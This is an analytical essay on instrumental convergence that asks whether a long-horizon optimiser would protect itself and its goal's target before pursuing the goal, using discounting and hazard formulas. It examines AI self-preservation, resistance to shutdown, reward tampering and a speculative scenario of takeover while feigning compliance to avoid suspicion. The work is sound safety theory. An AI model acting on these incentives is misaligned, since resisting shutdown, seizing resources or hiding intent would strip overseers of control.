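# Whether an optimiser with an unbounded planning horizon would first protect itself and its target

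## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis, in the theory of artificial intelligence, that agents with very different goals would use some of the same means to achieve them, including staying in existence. A more specific claim is that an agent that plans with no cut-off date, and cares about the distant future almost as much as about next year, would remove threats to itself and to whatever its goal is about before pursuing the goal.

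Suppose an agent's only aim is for as many paperclips as possible to exist a million years from now, and that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that a meteorite destroys the agent, its factory and its stock. The risk over ten years is one in 100,000, which few factory owners would spend money to reduce. Over the full million years it is about 63%, so the agent has a reason to build telescopes and some means of deflecting meteorites. Leaving the paperclip machines idle for a few decades while it does so would lose very little of a million years' production.

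The claim has two parts, that protection comes first and that the agent still reaches the goal later. Either part can fail without the other. An impatient agent, or one facing very mild threats, might start on the paperclips at once. Another might deal with the meteorites, then volcanoes, then the ageing of the sun, and never make a paperclip. The claim is also conditional, because it is about what an agent with a certain kind of goal and a certain attitude to time would do, not about whether anyone has built one.

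### The terms, with a leaking roof

Suppose a woman wants to paint a mural on the ceiling of the largest room in her old house, purely for the sake of having the mural. That is her final goal. Earning money for paint is an instrumental goal, and she would drop it if someone gave her the paint. One neighbour wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail round the world. They need money too, and all three need to stay alive. Instrumental convergence is this overlap in instrumental goals among agents with different final goals. The target is the thing in the world whose existence or condition the final goal is about, such as the painted ceiling for her or the stock of paperclips for the paperclip agent.

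The roof leaks. Mending it is a protective step that delays the mural by τ, the time the mending takes. If she finishes mending the roof before she starts painting, she is protecting first. The goal duration, T, is the time the painting takes, perhaps a year. If all she wants is a mural on the day of her daughter's wedding, that day is the due date, D, and it doesn't matter for her goal if the ceiling falls in the next morning.

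The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that some disaster destroys the house or the painter, given that both have lasted so far. After the repair it drops to h′. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the house has a 37% chance of standing for a century and less than one chance in 20,000 of standing for a thousand years. At 0.1% a year, its chance of standing for a thousand years is 37%. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) starts from the limiting case, in which a fixed chance of disappearing in each period makes death certain as time goes to infinity. Even a very small constant threat therefore matters to an agent that plans far enough ahead.

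An optimiser is an agent that picks the plan it expects to score highest by a fixed measure of value. A satnav, for example, picks the route it expects to take the fewest minutes. The painter is not an optimiser, because her tastes drift and she will settle for a decent mural. A Markov decision process is a model of choice in which an agent moves between states, collects rewards and knows the odds of where each action will lead. Backgammon is close to one if the opponent's habits are known, because it has positions, dice with known odds, a choice of moves and a payoff for winning. The best-known theorems on instrumental convergence use this model.

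### Looking far ahead and caring about what is there

The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent counts consequences. A household that budgets to the end of the month has a horizon of a month, while an unbounded horizon has no cut-off. An agent with an unbounded horizon may still care little about the distant future if its discount rate is high. The discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which an agent reduces the value of later results purely because they are later. A child who prefers one sweet today to two tomorrow has a very high discount rate. The rate does not cover doubt about whether a result will arrive, so a lender who wants the money now because the borrower may go bankrupt is reacting to a hazard.

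With a constant discount rate δ, a result t years away has the weight e^(−δt). At 5% a year, a result a century away counts for 0.7% of the same result today, and a result a thousand years away for about 2 parts in 10²². The weights of all future years add up to 1/δ, which at 5% is 20, so the entire future counts as much as twenty years at today's weight. Less than 1% of that total lies beyond the first hundred years. An agent with this discount rate counts every future year, so its horizon is unbounded, but it would do very little to prevent a disaster due in year 200.

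An agent could also have a discount rate of zero and a horizon of fifty years. It would protect its target for fifty years and let it be destroyed in the fifty-first. The claim about protection therefore requires both an unbounded horizon and a discount rate close to zero.

With no cut-off, no discounting and no hazard, a plan that yields one paperclip a year for ever and a plan that yields two both add up to infinity, so summing cannot rank them. A constant hazard h makes the sum finite, because the expected lifetime is then 1/h, or a hundred years at 1% a year. Hazard affects the sum in the same way as a discount rate δ, since the chance of surviving to year t multiplies the weight of year t, giving e^(−(δ+h)t). But δ is part of what the agent values, while h depends on its surroundings, which it can make safer through protection. Lowering h from 1% to 0.1% changes little for an agent with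 a high δ, but multiplies the expected future almost tenfold for an agent with δ near zero.

The discount rate also has to be the same at every distance. A commenter on the post *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, remarked that anyone who discounts at all must do so exponentially, as in the formula above, or suffer reversals of preference. This happens to people who discount the near future more steeply than the far future. The painter could decide every winter to mend the roof next spring before painting the ceiling, and then every spring paint the ceiling first. An agent that discounts this way might prefer protecting first to every other plan and never carry it out.

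### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument that an agent would protect itself without anyone telling it to comes largely from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who ran the company Self-Aware Systems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These drives include self-protection, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

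Omohundro (2007) set out the reasoning in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. A rational agent has a utility function, which gives each possible future a score, and beliefs about which futures will follow from which actions. It takes the action with the highest expected score. His standard example is a chess-playing machine whose score is the number of games it wins. If somebody switches the machine off, it wins no more games, so any action that makes switching-off less likely raises its expected score, even if the programmer never thought about survival.

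Omohundro expects real systems to become this orderly because disorder wastes resources. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such loops, and he appeals to a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities of this sort must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. However, showing that a system would gain by removing its flaws falls well short of showing that it will have removed them. Omohundro (2009) conceded part of this in *AGI-08 Talk*, adding that the incentive holds if the repair does not take too many resources.

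In his Summit talk, Omohundro said that an outcome in which the agent dies has the lowest possible utility. By his own scoring this is wrong, because a machine that wins a million games and then breaks down does better than one that sits in a vault for ever and wins none. Survival is worth only what the agent can do with it. If death were the worst outcome, the agent would never leave the vault, and the second part of the claim, that the goal comes later, could not be true.

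The meteorite case has no known first author, but one later version of the argument comes close to it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasoned that damage is usually local, so systems would harden themselves, store their data redundantly and spread copies of themselves over different places. Up to a certain size, a meteorite does this kind of local damage. Omohundro had mentioned a long horizon earlier, for another purpose, in the Summit talk, joking that the builder of a chess machine would find it wanting a spaceship, because most resources are in space, "especially if their time horizon is very long".

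In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled people standing up in his lectures, red in the face and screaming, over an argument that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, objected more calmly. It allowed for the intentional stance, which means describing an algorithm as if it had goals because the description is useful, but argued that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space that its designers defined.

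That is correct for ordinary chess engines. Such an engine chooses only among legal moves, and pulling out the plug is not one of them. More computing power only lets it search the same game more deeply. Omohundro's robot differs because he gives it actions in the physical world and a score that depends on what happens there. The objection therefore doesn't refute his argument for agents of that sort, but it does count against the phrase "of any design". An agent will protect itself from meteorites only if its model of the world can include them and it has some action that affects them.

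### Bostrom's wording

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more cautious form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios its later actions can make the goal more likely to be achieved. This gives the agent an instrumental reason now to try to survive. Even an agent that places no final value on its own survival would, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", care about it to some degree.

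Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a pull like hunger, which willpower may or may not resist. Few people would say they have a drive to file a tax return, yet most have good instrumental reasons to do it. He also doubted that bodily survival would matter much to software that can copy itself, because a duplicate with the same final goal could replace the original.

The qualifier "to some degree" is easier to defend than Omohundro's claim that an agent would do almost anything to avoid death, but it is too weak to imply the claim about meteorites. Some reason for self-protection might justify only a fire extinguisher. Bostrom's argument is about the agent and doesn't separately mention the target, so extending it to the target takes a further step. That step is simple, since an agent that wants paperclips to exist in a million years loses if they are destroyed, whether or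 not it survives.

### Where "first" comes from

Omohundro and Bostrom give a reason for self-protection. The idea that protection would come before nearly everything else was stated explicitly in about 2011 by a commenter, apparently Tim Tyler, in the same LessWrong discussion, beneath *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*. The commenter wrote that many agents that are serious about their long-term goals "will first take control" of large quantities of space, time and resources, before doing very much else, to avoid bad fates such as getting eaten by aliens. The commenter gave "God's utility function" as one name for the idea. Tyler's *God's Utility Function* discusses which quantity the universe maximises as it runs.

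The comment included the proviso that discounting or added constraints would prevent the behaviour but make the long-term goal less likely to succeed. The proviso is right, but whether this is a loss depends on how much one values the distant future. An agent that discounts heavily loses nothing by its own measure when it neglects the year 100,000. Only someone who wanted that distant result at full value would lose something. The rest of the comment is a couple of sentences of assertion, with no argument that taking control must come first rather than early or alongside the work. It is also broader than the claim about meteorites, because seizing resources is only one way to be safe, and deflecting a meteorite requires far less than a galaxy's resources.

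Tyler's other names for the idea trace back to earlier posts by two writers. Richard Hollerith, describing what he called "goal system zero", ranked the security and robustness of whatever process pursues the goal first in a list of aims. He expected this to mean sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. A blogger known as Roko coined "universal instrumental values" and went further, proposing that people adopt as final goals the things that most agents would pursue as means. The claim about protection does not depend on this advice about what to value. It also does not depend on a related proposal to secure the universe and then switch to one's real values, although that plan has the same two stages.

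"First" can mean first in importance or first in time, and the claim concerns time. The painter cares more about the mural than the roof, which she values only for the sake of the mural and whatever else she wants from the house, but she may still have to mend the roof first. Varnish protects the mural, perhaps better than anything else she could do, but she has to apply it last. A proof that protection is valuable to an agent, even enormously valuable, therefore does not show when the agent would do it.

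Omohundro did argue about timing, though for other drives. In the 2013 text, he reasoned that an improvement in efficiency uses resources once but brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so the sooner it comes, the more it yields. The same reasoning applies to protection if its effect lasts. But he also wrote there that a rational system divides its resources so that a small increase in any part's share would add the same amount to expected utility. An agent that followed this rule would often protect and produce at the same time, as a shipping company both insures its ships and sails them. It would protect first, in the strict sense, only if each early hour and each early ton of steel added more to the final stock of paperclips when used for protection than when used to make paperclips.

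## What the goal needs to go on existing

Time spent on protection helps an agent achieve its goal only if the goal depends on something that has to last. If we know only that the goal involves paperclips, we can't tell what has to last. One agent might want to have made a paperclip once, while another might want paperclips to exist for the rest of time. Only the second agent has much reason to use a telescope to watch for distant threats.

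A usable description of a goal specifies the target, the dates on which its condition counts, and whether the score is all-or-nothing or grows with the amount. Given that description, we can test whether the agent has to survive past a future date by supposing that it vanishes then, while everything else carries on, and checking whether the expected score falls. The same test works for the target. Each has to survive for as long as its loss would lower the score, and the two periods often differ. If a painter finishes a ceiling mural a week before the wedding it is meant for, her death the next day would not spoil it, but the ceiling has to stay up until the wedding.

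### Five kinds of goal

Fetching a coffee is a short, one-time goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used it to explain why a machine would disable its off-switch: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). The robot therefore needs to survive only for the ten minutes that the errand takes. If the risk of a meteorite strike is one in a million per year, the risk during those ten minutes is about one in 50 billion, so the robot can ignore it. It has more reason to guard against a person reaching for the switch, who could stop it before it finishes.

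Suppose instead that a machine's goal is to carve a statue once, and that the work takes 300 years. The machine and the block both have to survive until the statue is finished. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the machine has a 5% chance of finishing, and at 0.1% a year it has a 74% chance. Once the statue is finished, the goal has been achieved, even if the statue and the machine are destroyed a second later.

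If a goal is due on a fixed date D, the guarding has to continue until then. The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a million years needs its stock to last until that date, but doesn't need to last that long itself. If its body contains enough steel for 10,000 paperclips, its best plan is to turn itself into paperclips just before the date. By contrast, an agent that must make a thousand paperclips *before* a date doesn't need any of them to exist *on* that date. A deadline also depends on the agent's clock, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) notes that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock.

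If the goal is for a statue to stand for ever, the statue has to survive at every date, but its maker is needed only until somebody else can guard it equally well. Bostrom described an agent with a goal of this sort, which cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. He argued that it would still gather resources from the rest of the universe, partly to compute better uses for the region and partly to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it. Once self-copying space probes exist, a single launch can provide an ever-growing supply of material, so even tiny gains in safety would be worth pursuing. The argument depends on resources being that easy to get, and Bostrom allowed that an agent without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, might not gather them. It does show that a small target can justify an enormous protective effort. But if the statue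 already stands, keeping it safe is nearly the whole goal, so there is little other work that protection could come before.

The last kind of goal is to maximise a total over all time. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines its agent this way, with a score that multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts. Making paperclips last longer then counts as much as making more of them. If a factory makes a million paperclips a year and each rusts away after ten years, ten million exist at any time. A coating that makes them last twenty years would double that number, as would a second factory.

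An agent with this goal has to decide whether to guard the factory or the stock. Suppose the factory makes the same number of paperclips every year for a million years, the paperclips never rust, and nobody would rebuild the factory. Early on, there is little stock to lose, but losing the factory would prevent nearly all future production. If one unit is a year's output lasting for one year, then after t years of a period of H years, destroying the stock would remove t(H − t) units and destroying the factory would remove (H − t)²/2. These are equal at t = H/3, so the factory is worth more than the stock for about the first 333,000 years, and the stock is worth more afterwards.

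| Kind of goal | Example | How long the agent must survive | How long the target must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done once and soon | A cup of coffee | Until delivery, a few minutes | Until delivery |
| Done once after long work | A statue that takes 300 years to carve | For T, unless another carver can take over | For T, as unfinished work; not afterwards |
| Due at a fixed date | A mural on the wedding day | For T, then until D only if the target needs it as a guard | Until D |
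| A state to be kept up | A statue that must always stand | Until an equally good guard takes over | For ever |
| A total over all time | Paperclips multiplied by the time they last | As long as it can add to the total or protect it better than others can | As long as possible; each loss lowers the total |

An agent may have several final goals, each with its own row in the table. Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) points out that survival can help with one goal but hinder the agent's goals as a whole, for example if the agent also values respect for human preferences and people want to switch it off. The table therefore lists what each goal needs, and the agent's behaviour depends on the weight it gives each goal.

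### Thirty-two paperclips

The table lists a one-time goal as needing nothing further once it is achieved, which assumes the agent knows it has achieved it. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected score. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no other goal that would give it a reason to stop.

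Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, it gives no possible event a probability of zero, and it values only reaching at least its stated goal. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can guard against a miscount by making a million. If it wants exactly a thousand, extra ones would spoil the result, but it can still keep recounting the ones it has. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that goals tied to a date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, though an agent unsure of the time might entrench anyway.

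At 99.999% confidence, the figure in the example, all the remaining checking can add at most one part in 100,000 to the value of the goal. The agent would stop checking once it had to pay more for electricity than removing the remaining doubt was worth, or if a second goal offered a better use of the time. Bostrom's case includes the condition that the agent gives up nothing relevant by acquiring further resources.

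Without such a penalty, the agent has a reason to deflect meteorites, because it can't recount the paperclips after one hits. The paperclips become worth guarding as evidence, even though the goal requires only that they were made. But making 32 paperclips takes a few minutes and secures almost all of the value, so the agent would do that at once and build its defences afterwards, contrary to the claim that it would protect itself and its target first.

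### Copies and successors

Bostrom's point that a duplicate can replace the original extends to any equally competent successor with the same goal, as long as the goal is about something outside the agent. If the goal is to keep a statue standing, for example, another guard can do that just as well. Bostrom considered keeping the goal unchanged "even more fundamental than survival", because an agent that survives with a new goal stops working for the old one. An agent that wants to make paperclips would therefore rather be replaced by another agent with that goal than survive with a different one.

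The agent's survival is worth the difference between what would happen with it and what would happen without it. If the agent is the only possible guard, that difference may be all the value at stake. If a successor has a 99% chance of doing the job equally well and a 1% chance of failing completely, the difference is 1% of that value. Omohundro argued that copies would still usually want to preserve themselves, since each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. This is a good reason to distrust a helper with an unfamiliar design, but a much weaker reason to distrust an exact duplicate, because an agent that can read the duplicate's code has nearly as much evidence about the duplicate as about itself.

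An optimiser's survival can even hinder its goal. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself and leave the universe to the other. This makes sense if the weaker AI is using steel and energy that the stronger one would use better.

Some goals refer to the agent itself, so they depend on what counts as the agent. Omohundro's chess robot scores the games it wins, but this leaves open whether its duplicate's wins count. If they do, the robot can accept its own destruction as long as the duplicate keeps playing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, makes the related point that an agent's resistance to shutdown depends partly on what it considers shutdown. It adds that each running instance of a system may care about its own survival in addition to that of the larger entity it belongs to.

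### An agent that wants its own reward

In reinforcement learning, software learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. If an agent values the number itself, its target is a signal in its own sensors or memory, and a clone's reward adds nothing to it. Clones could help such an agent, but they couldn't carry on its goal in its place. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, thought that AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser, would probably replicate if it believed clones would be useful for its own goals.

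In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined agents modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. The reward-seeking agent uses it to set its reward to the maximum, 1, at every step. They calculated that an agent expecting half the maximum reward without the box will start using it, at the latest, once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

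Ring and Orseau then made the agent mortal by letting its surroundings overwrite its code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and gets no reward. An intact agent with the box gets a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward depends only on whether its code is intact. A "survival agent", whose sole aim is to keep its original code, is scored in exactly the same way, so the best possible reward-seeker and the best possible survival agent behave identically.

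This supports the idea that agent and target nearly coincide here, but the argument covers only the special case of an agent that already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" and "arguments" where they lacked rigorous proofs, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that their arguments about the box were not complete proofs. The code of Ring and Orseau's agent runs on a computer that is outside the world and cannot be damaged, so a meteorite could harm the agent only by altering its code.

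The argument doesn't show that protection comes first. In the model, every action has one part that programs the box and another that affects the world, so the agent can collect its full reward while it deals with threats. It never has to delay pursuing its goal, and τ involves no loss of reward.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which aims to reach a goal once, fits the claim more closely. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then start using the box. Ring and Orseau called this case less clear, because the agent might also pursue the goal in the real world and ignore the box. A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, also has to survive, but it can't be reduced to a survival agent, since an agent can stay intact without learning anything.

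Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made a related argument in a 2022 paper, and Cohen and Hutter explained it for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and an agent receives the number as its reward through a camera. The agent can't tell at first whether its reward follows the display or the camera. It tests this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens, finds that the reward follows the camera, and from then on tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever. More energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the camera from threats such as "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans", so the agent ends up trying to get all the usable energy on Earth for a fortress around it.

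The conclusion that the agent would defend even against meteorites depends on several assumptions. The agent has to take both explanations of its reward seriously, be able to test them easily, and be capable of winning a contest with humanity for energy. It also has to care about reward "forevermore". An agent with a planning horizon of an hour could tape the paper in place and do little else. The camera needs protection in any case, but the agent needs it only if the reward must reach the agent itself, or if nobody else would defend the camera. Here too, the agent can keep receiving reward while it builds defences.

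The order in which an agent secures itself and pursues its goal matters more if it can't yet seize its reward signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of seizing it later gives the agent a strong reason to preserve itself now. In the paper's speculative scenario, the agent could gain so much from tampering after a takeover that it might not pursue reward beforehand at all, except to avoid suspicion. This matches the two-stage pattern in the claim, with security first and the goal later.

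### When the agent's end serves the goal

A reward-seeker's interest in survival also depends on where zero lies on its reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the end of all observations and actions, and proves that for a value-maximising agent this is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever. An agent that knows its environment and whose rewards are never negative will avoid an action that means certain immediate death, provided that another action has an expected value above zero. If its rewards are always negative, it will choose death whenever it can.

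An agent that receives a reward of 0.3 a step has a reason to stay alive, but if its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, it receives −0.7 a step and has a reason to die. In standard models this subtraction leaves the ranking of all plans unchanged, but here it can change the ranking because the value of death stays at zero. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. If they ranged from −1 to 0 instead, the delusion box could give it at most 0 at every step, which is no better than death, so the agent would have no reason to guard its code.

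Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the sole final goal of shutting down, and placing obstacles in its way that people remove once it has done some useful work. With free access to its own off-button, it would press it. Once off, it can't keep checking that it has succeeded, as the 32-paperclip agent does. But an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might first build cyber defences so that nobody disables it permanently while it is off.

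Even an AI that wants to shut down permanently can have reason to prepare first. Conitzer worries that such an AI might launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that it really had shut down, or spend a long time arranging the world so that its plan couldn't fail. In the table's terms, permanent shutdown is a state to be maintained, and the target is the agent's own absence. Somebody might restart the machine, and the agent won't be there to stop them, so it has to put any safeguards in place before it shuts down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the plan could go wrong. If the agent comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

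## Calculating whether protection should come first

Even if its goal depends on something that has to last, an agent should protect first only if the gain in safety outweighs the delay. Protecting first delays work on the goal by τ years. During those years the agent and its target still face the full hazard h, because a protective measure such as a telescope for detecting meteorites doesn't work until it is finished. Afterwards they face only the lower hazard h′ each year. How long a delay this justifies depends on whether the goal yields value every year, once, or on a fixed date.

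### A goal that pays out every year

Suppose the goal yields a steady value u each year for as long as the agent and the target both exist. Discounting and hazard together give year t the weight e^(−(δ+h)t), and adding up all the years gives the value of starting at once:

u/(δ+h)

An agent that protects first gets nothing for τ years. It survives them with a chance of e^(−hτ), and discounting shrinks everything that follows by e^(−δτ). From then on it collects the same kind of sum as before, with h′ in place of h. The value of protecting first is therefore:

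e^(−(δ+h)τ) · u/(δ+h′)

Comparing the two values, u cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the factory produces ten paperclips a year or ten billion. Protecting first is better if the step is short enough:

τ < ln[(δ+h)/(δ+h′)] / (δ+h)

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more the future is worth once it is protected. The denominator, δ+h, is the rate at which value is lost while the agent waits for protection. The table gives the longest protective step worth taking against a serious hazard, which the step cuts by nine-tenths, and against the one-in-a-million meteorite hazard, which it halves.

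| Discount rate δ | Hazard falls from 1% to 0.1% a year | Hazard falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 years | 693,000 years |
| 0.1% a year | 155 years | 6 months |
| 1% a year | 30 years | 1.8 days |
| 5% a year | 2.7 years | 1 hour 45 minutes |

With no discounting, the mild threat justifies a far longer delay than the serious one, because halving any constant hazard is worth a delay of up to 69% of the agent's expected lifetime, and an agent that faces only the mild threat can expect to last a million years. With even slight discounting the order reverses, because nearly all of the years the defence would save are too distant to count for much.

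An agent that "hardly discounts" must therefore have a discount rate that is low compared with the hazard. A rate of 0.1% a year is low against a 1% hazard, but it is a thousand times the meteorite hazard, so the agent would spend at most six months on defences against the meteorite. If δ is much larger than either hazard, the limit is close to (h−h′)/δ², so halving the discount rate quadruples the limit. For the meteorite, if δ is also one in a million, the limit is about 144,000 years.

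At a discount rate of zero, a step that removed the hazard completely would justify any finite delay, because the protected future would be infinitely valuable. It is hard to imagine physical defences that leave no risk, so this case matters mainly as a warning about the formula.

### Why a worthwhile step comes at the start

The formula compares protecting first with never protecting. The agent could also make paperclips for a century and build its defences afterwards. Call the value of never protecting A and the value of protecting first B. If the agent works for s years and then takes the protective step, its plan is worth:

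A + e^(−(δ+h)s) · (B − A)

The agent gains the difference between B and A only if it survives to year s, and by then discounting has shrunk it. If B is larger than A, every year of waiting makes the plan worse, so the agent should take the step immediately. If B is smaller, the agent should never take it.

The result depends on the hazard being constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that only a constant hazard gives a memoryless survival curve, so an agent that has lasted fifty years has the same prospects as on its first day. If protection is worth the delay it causes on one day, it is worth it every day, and the agent has no reason to put it off. A comet due in 500 years would break this pattern, as would a telescope that gets cheaper to build every year.

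Waiting can also be better if the protective step is itself dangerous but becomes safer with time. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching superintelligent AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his model, a successful launch cuts people's yearly chance of dying from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400, but the launch may kill everyone, and safety research gradually lowers that risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about eight months. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the wait to about two years and eight months, because the extra centuries of life come much later than the danger of the launch. Bostrom found that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better as well as longer.

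### When a hazard acts like a discount rate

The value of starting at once depends on δ and h only through their sum. An agent with a 1% discount rate and no hazard will therefore rank plans the same way as an agent with no discount rate and a 1% hazard, provided that neither can change the hazard.

Researchers in reinforcement learning use this equivalence to explain the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention that one can justify a constant γ by assuming that the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives the formula γ = e^(−λ) for a known constant hazard λ, so a γ of 0.99 a year corresponds to a hazard of about 1% a year.

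The equivalence ends once the agent can reduce the hazard. If both agents could build a shield that cuts a 1% hazard to 0.1%, the agent that faces the hazard would spend up to 230 years building it. The agent that merely discounts would spend no time on it, because it has no hazard to reduce. Lattimore and Hutter also report a proposal to drop explicit discounting and rely on features of the environment, including the risk of delay, to make early rewards preferable. That would be harmless in a model where the agent cannot affect the risk. But in a model where telescopes let the agent reduce the risk from meteorites, the change could lead an agent that would otherwise ignore meteorites to spend centuries on protection against them.

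Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, apply the same connection to advanced civilisations. They argue that steep discounting is rational in a dangerous environment, and that a mature civilisation that has minimised its risks would have little reason to discount steeply. This is right about the part of discounting that accounts for danger, but safety would not change an agent's intrinsic preference for earlier results.

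An agent may also be unsure how large the hazard is. The review *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's finding that averaging over possible hazard rates produces roughly hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens. It flattens because long survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along.

Uncertainty about the hazard can greatly change how long a delay an agent should accept for protection. Suppose an agent with no discount rate thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, and a protective step would halve either one. If it used the average hazard, 0.505%, it would accept a delay of up to 137 years. The correct calculation averages each plan's value across the two hazards, which raises the limit to about 6,800 years. The limit is higher because an agent facing a 1% hazard will probably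 be gone within a few centuries whatever it does, so nearly all the value at stake lies in the case where the hazard is low.

Uncertainty also weakens the rule that a worthwhile protective step should come immediately. If the step in this example takes 1,000 years, the agent does best to work for about 21 years first. If the hazard turns out to be high, the agent would never have finished the defences, but it will have produced something. Working first gains only about one year's output in 9,000 over protecting at once.

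### A goal achieved once

For a goal that the agent achieves once, after T years of work, both the agent and the unfinished work have to last until the end. If success is worth 1, starting at once is worth e^(−(δ+h)T). Protecting first is worth e^(−(δ+h)τ) · e^(−(δ+h′)T), because the agent waits through the protective step at the old hazard and then works at the new one. Protecting first is better if:

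τ < (h−h′)T/(δ+h)

With no discounting, this limit depends only on the proportion by which the hazard falls. A step that halves the hazard is worth taking if it lasts less than half of T, whether the hazard is one in ten or one in a billion. The limit is five minutes for a ten-minute errand and 500 years for a 1,000-year project. As with a steady yearly value, a worthwhile step should come at the start, because any work done before the step faces the higher hazard.

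Spending nearly five minutes on meteorite defence before fetching a coffee would be odd. The formula gives this result only because the robot cares about nothing except its chance of success and has nothing else to lose by waiting. At a hazard of one in a million per year, a one-minute precaution that halved the hazard would raise the chance of success by about one in 130 billion. If each minute of delay carried even a one-in-a-billion chance that the customer walked out, the robot should skip the precaution. A discount rate of 5% a year would also rule it out, cutting the limit on time spent on protection from five minutes to 0.006 seconds.

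In the 1,000-year project, protecting first raises the chance of finishing by enough to outweigh other drawbacks. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, an agent that starts at once has a 37% chance of finishing. If it first spends a century halving the hazard, its chance rises to 55%. Discounting still matters, because the protective step postpones the result. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the longest protective step worth taking falls from 500 years to 45, and at 5% it falls to just under 10.

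### A goal with a due date

If the result counts only on a fixed date D years from now and the work takes T years, the agent has D − T years to spare. A protective step that fits into that time doesn't make the result late, and finishing early would add no value.

Suppose a monument has to be standing 1,000 years from now and takes 100 years to build. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the monument or, before it is finished, its builder. Protective work that takes 50 years would cut that yearly chance to 0.01%. If the builder never does this work, the monument has a 37% chance of standing in 1,000 years. Building first and protecting afterwards raises this to 79%, and protecting first raises it to about 87%. The last two plans take the same amount of work, but protecting first also makes the century of building safer.

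No discount rate changes this order. Whichever plan the agent picks, the result arrives in year 1,000, so discounting multiplies all three chances by the same number, e^(−1000δ). Lattimore and Hutter show that multiplying every discount weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. The builder should protect first even at 5% a year, which makes the monument worth almost nothing at the start. The usual claim, which requires an agent that hardly discounts, is therefore too narrow for goals of this kind.

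The agent's planning horizon must still reach the due date, and the agent must have no better use for its time. If it has a second goal that it can achieve this year, or if the protective step uses up something it values today, a 5% discount rate will make the monument count for almost nothing by comparison. At that rate, a computer that stores discount weights as ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers would also round them down to zero after about 15,000 years, and all plans for later dates would then look equally good.

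Bostrom used a similar cancellation in a footnote to his 2012 paper. He imagined an agent that discounts future resources exponentially and collects them with self-reproducing space probes. Because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can grow only polynomially (for example, as the cube of time), while the discount weights shrink exponentially. Bostrom argued that the agent would still have reason to keep expanding, because discounting reduces the present value of the resources needed to send a probe 100 million years from now by the same factor as the present value of what the probe would collect, apart from a constant.

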